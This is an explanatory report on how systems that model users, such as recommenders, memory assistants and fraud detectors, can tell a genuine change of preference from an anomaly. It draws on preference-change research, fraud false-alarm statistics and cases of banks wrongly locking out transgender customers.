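# Changes of Mind and Anomalies: How Systems That Model Their Users Should Tell Them Apart and Respond

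## What it can mean when a person stops matching their profile

A user model is a computer system's stored or learned picture of one person, which the system uses to predict or serve what that person wants. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the idea to a handful of papers from the late 1970s, including Rich's 1979 account of Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian. Grundy assigned each reader to stereotypes (ready-made bundles of traits that tend to go together), recommended novels on that basis and adjusted the stereotypes as readers responded. Most later systems learn from the person's own clicks, purchases and messages instead, but they still infer what someone will probably do or want next from what they did before.

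Different systems take that step for different purposes. A recommender, such as the one that orders the dishes in a food delivery app, ranks items by how likely the user is to engage with them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many researchers presume the most likely item is also the most rewarding. An assistant with memory keeps notes or a running summary of past conversations and applies them to new ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which describes ChatGPT's memory, gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a preference the assistant should follow from then on. A fraud detector compares each payment with the payer's usual habits. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank may skip its stronger identity check on a payment it rates as low-risk, provided it finds no "abnormal spending or behavioural pattern".

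*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that builds a profile by monitoring a person's screen and writing sentences about that person, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation, it infers "invited to a friend's wedding" at 1.0 and "needs to buy or rent a suit" at 0.4. Each sentence also has a decay factor, so that "is a Ph.D. student" lasts longer than "is debugging a memory leak", and the system revises its sentences as it makes new observations. Eighteen people judged the sentences that the system had drawn from their email. They rated about 76 percent accurate overall, including all of those with the highest confidence, and most of the sentences they rated inaccurate had low confidence scores.

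A departure is any act or statement that does not fit the user model, whatever its cause. Suppose a woman who has been a vegetarian for ten years, and has used the same delivery app throughout, orders a steak. This is a clear departure for the app but probably not for her bank, since the price is ordinary and the bank's system does not track what she eats.

### Behaviour, belief, preference and value

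In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) distinguish preferences from behaviour such as ordering a steak. They take preferences to be mental states that, together with beliefs, cause choices. If "she prefers steak" only restated that she ordered it, they argue, it could not explain why she did. They reject the theory of revealed preference, which much of economics has used to read preferences directly from behaviour. On that theory, a person strictly prefers lentils to steak if and only if she never picks steak when she could have had lentils. One steak in ten years would then establish that she no longer strictly prefers lentils, even if ordering it was a slip.

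A change in belief can change what a person chooses without changing what they fundamentally want. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, you are indifferent between two lottery tickets until you learn that the left one is the winner. They call a preference like the one for the left ticket derived, and the wish to win, which you had all along, fundamental. If our vegetarian thought that the "steak" was made of mushrooms, her order came from a false belief, and her preference about meat has not changed.

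People's preferences come from their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a preference as a bare ordering of two options, with no reason attached, that people construct from richer concepts such as health or beauty. Two vegetarians with identical records may therefore care about different things. If one avoids meat for the animals' sake and the other for her heart, new medical advice could lead the second to start eating steak, even though she values her health as much as before.

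When Hal Herzog and Morgan Childers asked former vegetarians why they had gone back to meat, the most common answer was health, followed by hassle and cravings, according to Econlib (2013). Ethical reasons came last. The profile entry "vegetarian" reduces years of a person's behaviour to one word and omits the reasons, which a system would need to guess what that person will want next.

### Seven explanations for one steak

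The dullest explanation is chance variation. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that people choose the better option more often, without always choosing the best. The usual formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

When β is zero the person chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. Suppose she prefers lentils to steak, and β times the gap in utility is 5. The chance that she orders steak is then 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 1 in 150, so a thousand orders should include about seven steaks. Her thousand orders included none, which at those odds would happen in about one in 800 such histories. The gap must be wider than that, so random choice is a poor explanation for tonight's order, though she may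 still have tapped the wrong dish by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people depart from their best option in systematic ways that random noise does not capture.

The user model may also have been wrong from the start. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2019), in *When vegetarians eat meat*, surveyed 243 Americans who called themselves vegetarian or vegan, and 51 percent had eaten meat since adopting the diet. Of the 108 who wrote about it, 13 said that they ate meat from time to time or regularly, or had done so earlier in their vegetarian years. Some regarded the diet as a flexible guideline. The researchers recruited online, partly with an advertisement about "cutting back on meat", so the sample may overrepresent people who follow the diet loosely. Still, the delivery app only has data on what she orders through it. If she has been eating burgers at work for ten years,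 the steak reveals an old error in the profile rather than a change in her.

Another person may be using the account, such as a thief or the account holder's teenage son with her phone. An order placed by that person carries no information about what she wants.

A passing circumstance would also explain the steak. Her father may be visiting and the steak is for him, or she may be eating it herself to avoid a fuss. Of the 63 people in the survey who gave a reason for eating meat, 22 had wanted to keep a social situation running smoothly, by far the largest group. Four had been travelling and wanted to try something new. One woman wrote that when a host who doesn't know she avoids meat cooks it for her, she eats a little because she would dislike being rude even more. She hasn't changed, since she always cared about courtesy as well as animals, and at most dinners she doesn't have to choose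 between them.

In a lapse, by contrast, she acts against values she still holds. Five of Rosenfeld and Tomiyama's respondents described cravings that felt almost beyond their control. It is less clear whether her preferences change during a lapse. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes temptation as a real but brief reversal of preference. For example, at one o'clock I want five minutes on social media, once I have logged on I want thirty, and after logging off I wish I had stopped at five. On this account, she prefers the steak while the craving lasts. Pettigrew also sets out a rival account, on which the craving was never part of her "true self" and her real preference stayed the same. On both accounts, she will want lentils tomorrow.

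An induced change is a change in preference caused by someone else's influence. A new partner may have spent months persuading the user to eat meat, or the app may have put steak at the top of her screen because steak earns more. The new preference must last after the influence stops, so giving in to pressure for one evening doesn't count. Six survey respondents ate meat because people around them urged them to, which explains the meal without any change in what they preferred.

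The last possibility is genuine change, where she orders steak because her own preferences or values are now different. This can happen even after ten years without meat. In an account published by Faunalytics (2015), Herzog describes his survey of 77 former vegetarians who had kept to the diet for nine years on average. Only people who had given up the diet could take part, so the survey shows that long-standing vegetarians do change, but not how many. There is also no sharp line between genuine and induced change. If an advertiser planted a preference, she now really has it, and whether it counts as her own depends on what one thinks makes a preference a person's own.

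A system that dismisses the steak as noise, error or fraud treats it as an anomaly, a departure from her profile that does not express what she wants. Under some of these explanations, the system would be right. The evidence that could distinguish the explanations varies from case to case.

| Explanation | What her later orders would look like | What else would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Vegetarian again, with no pattern to the exceptions | She cancels, or is surprised when the food arrives |
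| User model always wrong | Meat now and then, as before | Older meat purchases elsewhere; she never claimed to be strict |
| Another person | Meat only from certain devices or at certain times | An unfamiliar login or address; a failed identity check |
| Passing circumstance | Vegetarian until the same sort of occasion returns | Extra portions, a holiday, a foreign city |
| Lapse | Mostly vegetarian, with relapses | Regret; she still wants to avoid meat |
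| Induced change | Meat continues | A history of promotions or pressure before the first steak |
| Genuine change | Meat continues, and groceries and recipes shift too | She says so and stands by it |

When a person acts against their profile, the setting is a better clue than regret to whether they have changed their mind. Of the 87 respondents who described the setting in which they ate meat, 47 had been with family or at a special occasion. Of the 59 who mentioned their feelings, 32 reacted negatively, but some of them had eaten meat unknowingly and some out of politeness. A lack of regret doesn't prove a change of mind either. One man felt nothing in particular because, he wrote, "I still have the same beliefs".

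On the night of the first steak, the order history barely helps to tell the possible explanations apart. More orders help distinguish some of them, such as a circumstance from a lasting change. They do little to distinguish induced change from genuine change, because both can produce the same orders indefinitely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that, without prior assumptions about what people's preferences look like, any sequence of choices fits both a sensible set of preferences and a degenerate one that values exactly that sequence. To get further, a system needs a different kind of evidence, about what preceded the change or from the woman herself.

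### How preferences change

A person may stop matching their profile because their preferences have changed. Pettigrew sorts such changes by speed (gradual or abrupt), duration (lasting or brief) and cause (something outside the person, the consequences of their own choice, or nothing in particular). His example of a gradual, lasting change with no specific cause is the drift from left to right that some people undergo with age. A diagnosis of serious illness is an outside cause that can change someone's values abruptly and permanently. Becoming a parent may also change them abruptly and permanently, but as a consequence of the person's own choice. Joining the police may do so more slowly, as recruits tend to take on the conformist values of their colleagues. Temptation is abrupt and brief, and it also follows from a choice, such as logging on.

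An order history contains some information about how quickly a person's preferences changed, but almost none about why. It shows how long a change lasted only in retrospect, so a brief change and a lasting one look identical at the first steak. The apparent speed can also mislead, because a preference may shift slowly for years before it first shows in an order, and the app would then register a gradual change as a sudden one.

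Zhi-Xuan and colleagues classify changes by how they come about: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition. In adaptation, wants adjust to what is available, as when a vegetarian comes to like steak after two years in a town with nothing but steakhouses. Drift is change without a reason. In learning, she finds out something about the world or herself, for instance that she feels better when she eats meat. In reflection, she reconsiders what she values, and perhaps decides that her objection was always to factory farms, so she can eat steak from elsewhere. Volition is deliberate change, as when someone practises an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or adopts a new way of life.

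How a person's preference changed affects what a helpful system should aim at. If it changed through learning or reflection, there is a case for treating the later preference as better informed, and a system could try to serve what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. That standard gives no answer for drift and volition, because the new preference is no better informed than the old. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reserve the phrase "genuine value change" for these harder cases, whereas this report also applies it to a vegetarian who changes her values after reflection. They have a further concern about adaptation, because the conditions to which people adapt may be oppressive or addictive. In such cases, that someone has come to want what she can get is a poor argument for giving her more of it.

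### Identity and will

The steak raises two different questions for the app, the assistant and the bank. One is whether the person ordering it is really her, which they can check without relying on her profile or her opinion. The European Commission's rules name three kinds of proof: something only the user knows, such as a password; something only she possesses, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. These checks will usually let her through, whatever she is ordering, and stop a stranger.

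The other question, "Is this really what she wants?", concerns her will. The same rules treat proof of identity as proof of consent, in a clause about ensuring that the payer is the "legitimate user and therefore is giving consent". That inference works well enough for a stolen card, but it fails when a caller posing as her bank talks her into a transfer. She types her own password and approves the payment on her own phone, so every check correctly identifies her, but what she thinks she is approving is not what is happening. European lawmakers have noticed this gap, and the proposed Payment Services Regulation includes a dedicated right to a refund for this kind of impersonation fraud, according to PwC Legal (2026). The Council of the EU published the regulation's compromise text in April 2026, as Nonnemann (2026) reports in *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring*.

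A fingerprint reader can't show whether a change expresses the woman's will. The best source on that is normally the woman herself, and some products already rely on users in this way. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users that they can inform the assistant when something it remembers is wrong or out of date. She may be a less reliable source if she is deceived, drunk or under someone else's control, but even then the doubt is about whether her answer expresses her will, and ten years of eating lentils are only indirect evidence of that. If she says "I eat meat now" and means it as a decision, saying so is also part of what makes it true, and the old profile could not have contained it.

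## False alarms in fraud and security detection

Operators of fraud detectors and login systems often learn later whether a stranger was really involved, so their records show roughly how often customers set off alarms with their own activity.

### Scoring a payment or a login

A fraud detector turns a payment into a list of numbers, the numbers into a score, and the score into a decision. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, describe these steps for a model they built with data on about 900 million card transactions at the Spanish bank BBVA. Some of the numbers describe the payment itself, such as its amount, its currency and whether the customer was present. Others summarise the card's past payments, such as the average amount, the usual gap between payments, and the number of different merchants and countries. A program generated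 these summaries by applying simple operations one after another. For example, it could extract the hour of each past payment and average the hours, so that a payment at three in the morning would look odd on a card whose owner shops at lunchtime.

The model was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that each learn a series of yes-or-no questions from past payments labelled honest or fraudulent. Together they produce an estimated probability of fraud. The bank then needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks a payment or sends it to an analyst. A low threshold catches more fraud and stops more honest customers. Wedge and colleagues required their model to catch at least 89 percent of fraud. Among the thresholds that did so, they chose the one with the highest precision, meaning the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent:

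$$\gamma^* = \arg\max_{\gamma}\ \text{precision}(\gamma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TPR}(\gamma) \ge 0.89$$

Here γ is the threshold and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of fraud caught. The figure of 89 percent reflects a decision about how much fraud to let through, and nothing in the data determines it.

Login systems work similarly, but a suspicious sign-in usually triggers a challenge, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, instead of a refusal. According to *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), Google and Microsoft judge each sign-in by signals such as the reputation of the device and the network. People travel and buy new devices, so blocking every suspicious sign-in would lock out many rightful owners.

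### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the 99,900 honest payments, which is 999. It has then blocked 1,089 payments in all, and only about 8 percent of them are fraud. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.083$$

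The alarm raises the chance of fraud from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, or 8 percent, so the blocked customer is still much more likely to be honest. Catching all 100 fraudulent payments would raise the chance of fraud after an alarm only to 9 percent. Wrongly blocking 0.1 percent of honest payments instead of 1 percent would raise it to 47 percent.

People who hear that a detector correctly clears 99 percent of honest payments tend to expect most of its alarms to be real. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which shows up in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could raise only one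 false alarm per 100,000 records. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms would be real, and he expected that people would stop responding to them. Axelsson assumed these quantities, but his conclusion depends only on intrusions being very rare compared with ordinary activity.

One way to deal with false alarms is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In the payment example, a fraudulent payment is 90 times as likely as an honest one to set off the detector, so a second, independent alarm would raise the chance of fraud from 8 percent to 89 percent. But an honest customer's alarms are often not independent. Someone who has just moved to Portugal will set off the detector at the bakery for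 the same reason as at the airport, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence of fraud.

### How often alarms are wrong in practice

Wedge and colleagues tested their model on 1.852 million payments not used to build it. At the threshold that caught about 89 percent of fraud, 41 percent of the payments it flagged were fraudulent, compared with 11.7 percent for BBVA's existing system. A version that ignored the card's history reached 18.7 percent, so using that history spared many honest customers a false alarm. When the researchers refreshed their summaries of the history only every 35 days, the figure was still 36 percent. Most people's spending habits presumably change little in five weeks, but the test did not measure how a profile performs when it is years out of date.

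These figures overstate both systems' performance, because every card in the test had been used for fraud at some point. About 2.3 percent of the payments on those cards were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.014 percent in the bank's full data. The new model wrongly flagged 2.96 percent of honest payments in the test. That rate may well be different on cards with no history of fraud, but if it held across the whole bank, only about one in 250 flagged payments would be fraudulent.

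At first, the reduction in false alarms did not save the bank money, because the new model missed about as many frauds as the old system and the ones it missed cost more. The researchers then multiplied each score by the amount of the payment and set a new threshold. This cut the losses but more than doubled the model's false alarms.

| System | Honest payments flagged | Fees lost on them | Value of missed fraud | Total cost |
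|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, adjusted for amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

Wedge and colleagues counted only the bank's costs. They assumed that half of the wrongly blocked purchases would not go through on the bank's card, and that the bank would lose its 1.75 percent fee on each of those. On average, a false alarm on a €100 purchase costs the bank 88 cents, while a missed fraud of €100 costs it €100. At those rates, the bank breaks even when it blocks €114 of honest purchases to stop €1 of fraud. The researchers mention that refused customers may take their business elsewhere, but their calculation leaves out that loss and whatever the customers had to go without.

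Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer networks for intruders, also have trouble with false alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false alarms. The title's 99 percent is one analyst's estimate. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not consider false alarms a significant issue.

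Part of the disagreement may come from the term "false alarm". One interviewee distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", where the rule matches what its author intended but the activity has a legitimate cause. He thought most alarms were benign triggers. One company sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale sets off an alarm for database attacks, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. At another centre, analysts puzzled over a flood of unusual traffic until they found that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them.

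A benign trigger is a real departure from usual behavior that a system has mistaken for an anomaly. The tool has already detected what it was built to detect, so making it more sensitive wouldn't help. The analyst doesn't know the reason for the departure, but a nearby colleague often does.

Axelsson feared that frequent false alarms would teach security staff to ignore real ones. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that such mistrust may have contributed to the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, where a security team did not act on a genuine alarm about software designed to steal customers' card data. Analysts who do examine alarms can be fairly accurate. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which twelve employees of one security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were correct in 83 percent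 of their decisions, a rough figure given the small sample, but rarely gave a correct justification. When analysts can't explain a decision, the people it affects will find it hard to contest.

Doerfler and colleagues measured what happens when a system challenges people, by asking for extra proof of identity, instead of blocking them. They studied 1.2 million challenges that Google gave in 2017 and 2018 to users it believed were legitimate. When people were challenged while signing in from an unfamiliar device and network, only 47.8 percent got in during the same session. Within a week, 97.3 percent had got in, but that may be too late for someone who needs a boarding pass the same day. Among people who only had to enter a password on a familiar device or network, 89.5 percent got in during the same session and 95.8 percent within a week. Some of the challenged users were probably hijackers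 whom the researchers could not identify, so the same-session rate for legitimate users was probably somewhat higher than 47.8 percent.

Google's system stopped more than 99.99 percent of automated hijacking attempts and 92 percent of those that began with phishing, in which a criminal tricks the owner into revealing a password. The challenges that stopped phishers best were also hard for owners to pass. A prompt on the owner's phone stopped 99 percent of phishing attempts, but only 38 percent of users on unfamiliar devices passed it. About 77 percent could say where they had last logged in, but that question stopped only 10 percent of phishers.

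### Customers whose voices did not fit the record

When a customer calls a bank, the profile may be just a name and a title on a screen. Staff at several British and Canadian banks have locked transgender customers out of their accounts, suspecting an impostor because the caller's voice seemed wrong for the recorded gender. Some of these customers had already told the bank about their transition.

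In one such case, reported in 2015, a bank concluded that a man was using a trans woman's card after a member of staff raised concerns about the pitch of her voice, according to PinkNews' *Bank ordered to pay compensation after mistaking trans woman for ‘fraud’*. VERCIDA's *Bank mistcontrued my sex change for fraud* adds that she had already given the bank medical records of an operation three years earlier. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, awarded her £500.

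Drew Dalziel told Santander in March 2017 that she was transitioning. When she rang in July to query a charge, she gave the correct security information, but a representative blocked her account because she "sounded like a man", as IBTimes' *Transgender woman locked out of Santander account* reports. The bank asked for a copy of her ID to unblock it, but her passport with the new name and gender was not ready. She borrowed from relatives for a week, until a newspaper contacted the bank. Santander had changed the gender in its database after her notice in March but had added no explanation. This may have made things worse, because a deep voice would have matched the old entry. Staff told her that gender was part of the security checks, according to PinkNews' *Trans woman’s bank account blocked because she ‘sounded like a man’*. The bank later said that its staff had not followed its process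 for customers who were transitioning.

A year later Santander froze the accounts of Sophia Reis. She had also passed security, and had told the bank her new name the previous November. In the BBC's *Trans woman's bank account frozen in 'sounded like man' row*, she says staff have since put a note on her account but cannot promise it won't happen again. According to PinkNews' *Trans woman in battle with bank* (2019), Ellen Westerleigh had informed HSBC several times and answered every security question correctly, but staff still sent her to a branch, and her new card came with the title "Mr".

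In Canada, Emily-Rose Kinsley told the magazine Xtra that a TD Bank employee had locked her out without asking any security questions, and that she went without food for two days because she had no money. Another TD customer, Sam, passed the security questions and was still refused. At her branch, she learned that a note on her file said "a guy called in pretending to be" her. The bank had recorded its own mistake as a fraud it had prevented. VICE's *Bank Security Measures Are Making Life Difficult for Trans Customers* reports that Enok Ripley, whose voice had changed with hormone therapy, would have had to travel thousands of kilometres to the right branch, and left the account suspended for about a month.

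In all of these cases, an employee became suspicious because of how the customer sounded. *A Biometric Horror Story That Banks (and other authenticators) Better Learn From* (Sloane, 2018) treats the Reis case as a failure of voice-recognition software, but the BBC describes a refusal by a member of staff. TD's spokesman referred to "voice authentication", which also suggests software, but the customers say employees judged them by ear. An operator at another Canadian bank, BMO, told VICE that comparing the voice with the listed gender was standard procedure there, but that correct answers to further questions should have settled the matter. She also said that operators often lose their jobs for letting an impostor in, but rarely for turning away a real customer.

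The Financial Ombudsman Service examined the practice more closely in a 2024 decision against Lloyds. Miss A was in Jordan, visiting parents she had not seen for seven years, and had tried several times to transfer money. The ombudsman accepted that the repeated attempts justified two security checks. Miss A passed security, but an employee then blocked her whole account because her voice did not seem to fit her name and title. Lloyds told her to visit a branch with photo ID, so she flew home early. It had to pay her £750 for the distress, plus the cost of the flight and her phone calls. The ombudsman held that comparing a voice with the gender on file is not a valid way to identify a security risk. Pitch varies widely within any gender, gender identities are diverse, thieves can be of any gender and can alter their voices, and employees listen with different expectations.

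A mismatch between a caller's voice and the account can still be evidence of fraud, despite the point about thieves. If half of all impostors sounded wrong for the account, and only one honest customer in a hundred did, a mismatch would multiply the odds of fraud by fifty. But a transgender woman with a deep voice produces the mismatch on every call, so for her it can't be evidence of an impostor, who would be no more likely to produce it than she is. Security questions can still distinguish her from an impostor. In another case, in which a catalogue company hung up on a woman called Lucy, the Financial Ombudsman Service concluded that the company should have asked her more security questions instead.

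An average false-alarm rate hides such customers. If 999 honest people make 100 payments each and the bank wrongly blocks 1 percent of the payments, each person could have one payment refused, or ten people could have nearly all of theirs refused. People who are not transgender are also at risk. TD cancelled a gay man's card because an employee mistook him for a woman, although he had banked there for over a decade, according to Xtra's *Gay man’s bank card cancelled because he sounds like a woman*.

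False alarms also occur when employees cannot use their own judgement. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026), an older New Zealander failed a set of questions that staff had no power to vary. One was when she had opened a particular account, which few long-standing customers could have answered. The scheme found no breach of duty but suggested that the bank review its questions.

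In early 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service ruled on a complaint from a first direct customer who had failed the bank's automated Voice ID check and blamed his regional accent. The ombudsman found no evidence that his accent was the cause, thought a poor phone line might be, and rejected the complaint, partly because staff had offered him other ways to prove who he was.

### From stolen cards to changed minds

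The base-rate problem also affects systems that model preferences. Suppose the delivery app from the vegetarian's story treats every steak ordered on a vegetarian's account as a probable mistake or theft. Mistakes and thefts are rare, so most of the orders it queries will be genuine. If the app instead treats every steak as a change of mind, it will often be wrong, because lasting changes are rarer than orders explained by a guest, a holiday or a craving. To know which policy errs less, the app's designers would need to know how common each explanation is among steak orders.

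The burden would probably be uneven here too. Someone who converts, emigrates or falls ill may depart from their old profile in many ways at once, and so would attract the most queries in the months when they are least able to deal with them. Many errors would also go unrecorded. A customer whose card is wrongly declined at the till may use another card without complaining to the bank. If an app stopped offering steak to someone who now wants it, it would record no steak orders, just as it would if that person didn't want steak.

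With fraud, there is usually a fact to check afterwards. A cardholder reads her statement and reports the payments she did not make. Wedge and colleagues could calculate precision only because they matched 111,897 such reports to payments. No similar record shows whether the vegetarian's steak order reflected a genuine change of mind, and her later orders may not settle it either. If she goes back to lentils, she may have lapsed for a while, or she may have changed her mind twice. Even her own later account may be shaped by whatever change took place. Without agreed labels, nobody can count false changes of mind, so nobody can set a threshold that catches 89 percent of them.

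The voice cases are closer to preference change than a stolen card is, because the customer really had changed and the record was out of date or only partly updated. But the bank was still asking whether the caller was the account holder, and it could answer that by checking a passport.

Fraud also involves an attacker who gains whenever the system relaxes. A bank that believed every caller would attract impostors, so it has good reason to discount what a caller says until she proves who she is. Google's system similarly accepts more trouble for honest users in order to let in fewer hijackers, according to Doerfler and colleagues. When a woman decides to eat meat, nobody is impersonating her, so discounting her word doesn't keep out a thief. Manipulation is the closest case to an attack, because someone else may profit from what she now wants. But a bank that stops a thief is usually doing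 what its customer would ask, whereas an app that resists a manipulated preference has to refuse what the customer herself wants at that moment.

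## How often preferences change, and how a system can infer it

When a vegetarian orders a steak, the probability that she has changed her mind depends on how often people change their preferences and how often they make unusual choices without having changed. Even within two weeks, people contradict themselves often enough to make a change of mind hard to tell from an anomaly.

### The same question on different days

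Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked laypeople which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

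Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people would not remember them. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These figures combine repeats that were days apart with repeats inside a single session of about 22 minutes, when few people can have revised their moral outlook, so they do not measure the rate of lasting change.

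To find out whether people's way of deciding had changed as well, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much each feature mattered to that person. They then compared the choices that one person's models predicted in 10,000 random cases. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Splitting the participants at the median on each measure gave four groups:

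| Answers to repeated cases | Decision model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed them down |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights considerably |

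The group sizes show that the two kinds of instability usually occur together. They don't show how common instability is, because a median split puts about half of any sample on the unsteady side.

AI models trained on people's answers predicted the unsteady participants less well. When each person had their own neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both ways than for people who were steady in both. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, since no model can perfectly predict a person who answers the same question differently at different times. But for the least steady group, predictions also got worse as more questions passed since training, in three of the four sessions tested as starting points. Random wavering alone would have kept the error constant, so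 the way these people decided was probably changing.

The choices could not show what was changing, or why. People who relied on fewer features in later sessions may have grown tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most. Or they may have worked out through practice what mattered to them, as people often do when they face unfamiliar choices. Either way, they could end up giving every kidney to the patient with more years to gain. An AI system should follow the earlier answers if the cause was fatigue, and the later ones if it was reflection. The unsteady participants' answers are just as ambiguous, because these people may not have formed a view yet, or may have thought each case through afresh because the stakes were high. Response times don't resolve the ambiguity either, since people who took longer were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

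Some methods give recent choices more weight, which suits genuine change, and others discount inconsistent answers as noise, which suits fatigue. Each method is wrong for the other situation. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems will need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

### Preferences before and after an event

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to measure how everyday preferences change around events in their lives. In each of seven surveys, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 preferences about matters such as food, daily routine and risk. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and chose and rated six preferences it might affect. In the following survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The researchers collected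 83,024 ratings in all.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which is the distance from neutral to the top of the scale. Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway, and for which they had all the ratings, 17.5 percent met this standard (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13.2 to 21.9 percent). The answer depends heavily on how large a move has to be:

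| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

A designer who wants a base rate for preference change could therefore defend almost any figure between 7 and 70 percent. The 17.5 percent is also probably too high for preferences in general, because participants picked the six preferences they expected the event to affect. The calculation leaves out events that people cancelled or postponed, so it has no comparison group to show how many ratings would have changed anyway. The kidney study suggests some would have. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. All the events were planned, so they did not include sudden bereavements or unwelcome diagnoses.

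Behaviour on social media suggests that most interests last at least a month. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests through more than a million likes, views, skips and other interactions over 30 days. Users kept returning to 77 percent of these interests. About a fifth were either fading (13 percent) or new and growing (8 percent), and 1 percent were short bursts.

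But the 200 users in these trajectories are synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of roughly ten people with similar interests and draws each synthetic user from such a pool. An interest may therefore seem to fade partly because of whose clicks were sampled. What people engage with also depends on what the platform shows them, so an apparent loss of interest in cycling could mean that the user is bored with it or that the feed has stopped showing it.

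### How well people foresee their own changes

Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how much their preferences will change, so a system may have to estimate how long a preference will last rather than rely on their predictions. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered, whether in personality, values or preferences such as favourite food, music and hobby. People would also pay more to see their current favourite band in ten years' time than others would pay for a concert that week by their favourite band from ten years ago.

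Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memory, so people may exaggerate how much they have changed but be right about how much they will change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. For personality, they used MIDUS, an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52. Current and remembered personality scored 0.51, while current and predicted personality scored 0.65, so people seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the survey's two tests were taken on different days, and answers vary a little from day to day even in people who haven't changed. The researchers had no such survey for preferences, so they argued instead that people reliably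 remember simple facts such as who their best friend was.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out another weakness in the preference study, as Berreby reports on the website Big Think. Suppose that each of your five favourites has a 30 percent chance of changing within ten years. Your best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so you can predict no change five times without any bias, even though there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will change. This objection does not affect a separate test in which 1,163 people rated how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They too predicted less change than they remembered.

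In *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) compared people's predictions with what later happened to the same people. The 2,390 MIDUS participants had predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in ten years, and they rated their satisfaction again about nine years later. Of these, 37.7 percent had expected about the right amount of change, 26.4 percent too much and 35.9 percent too little. Since most people were accurate or expected too much change, Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion did not hold here.

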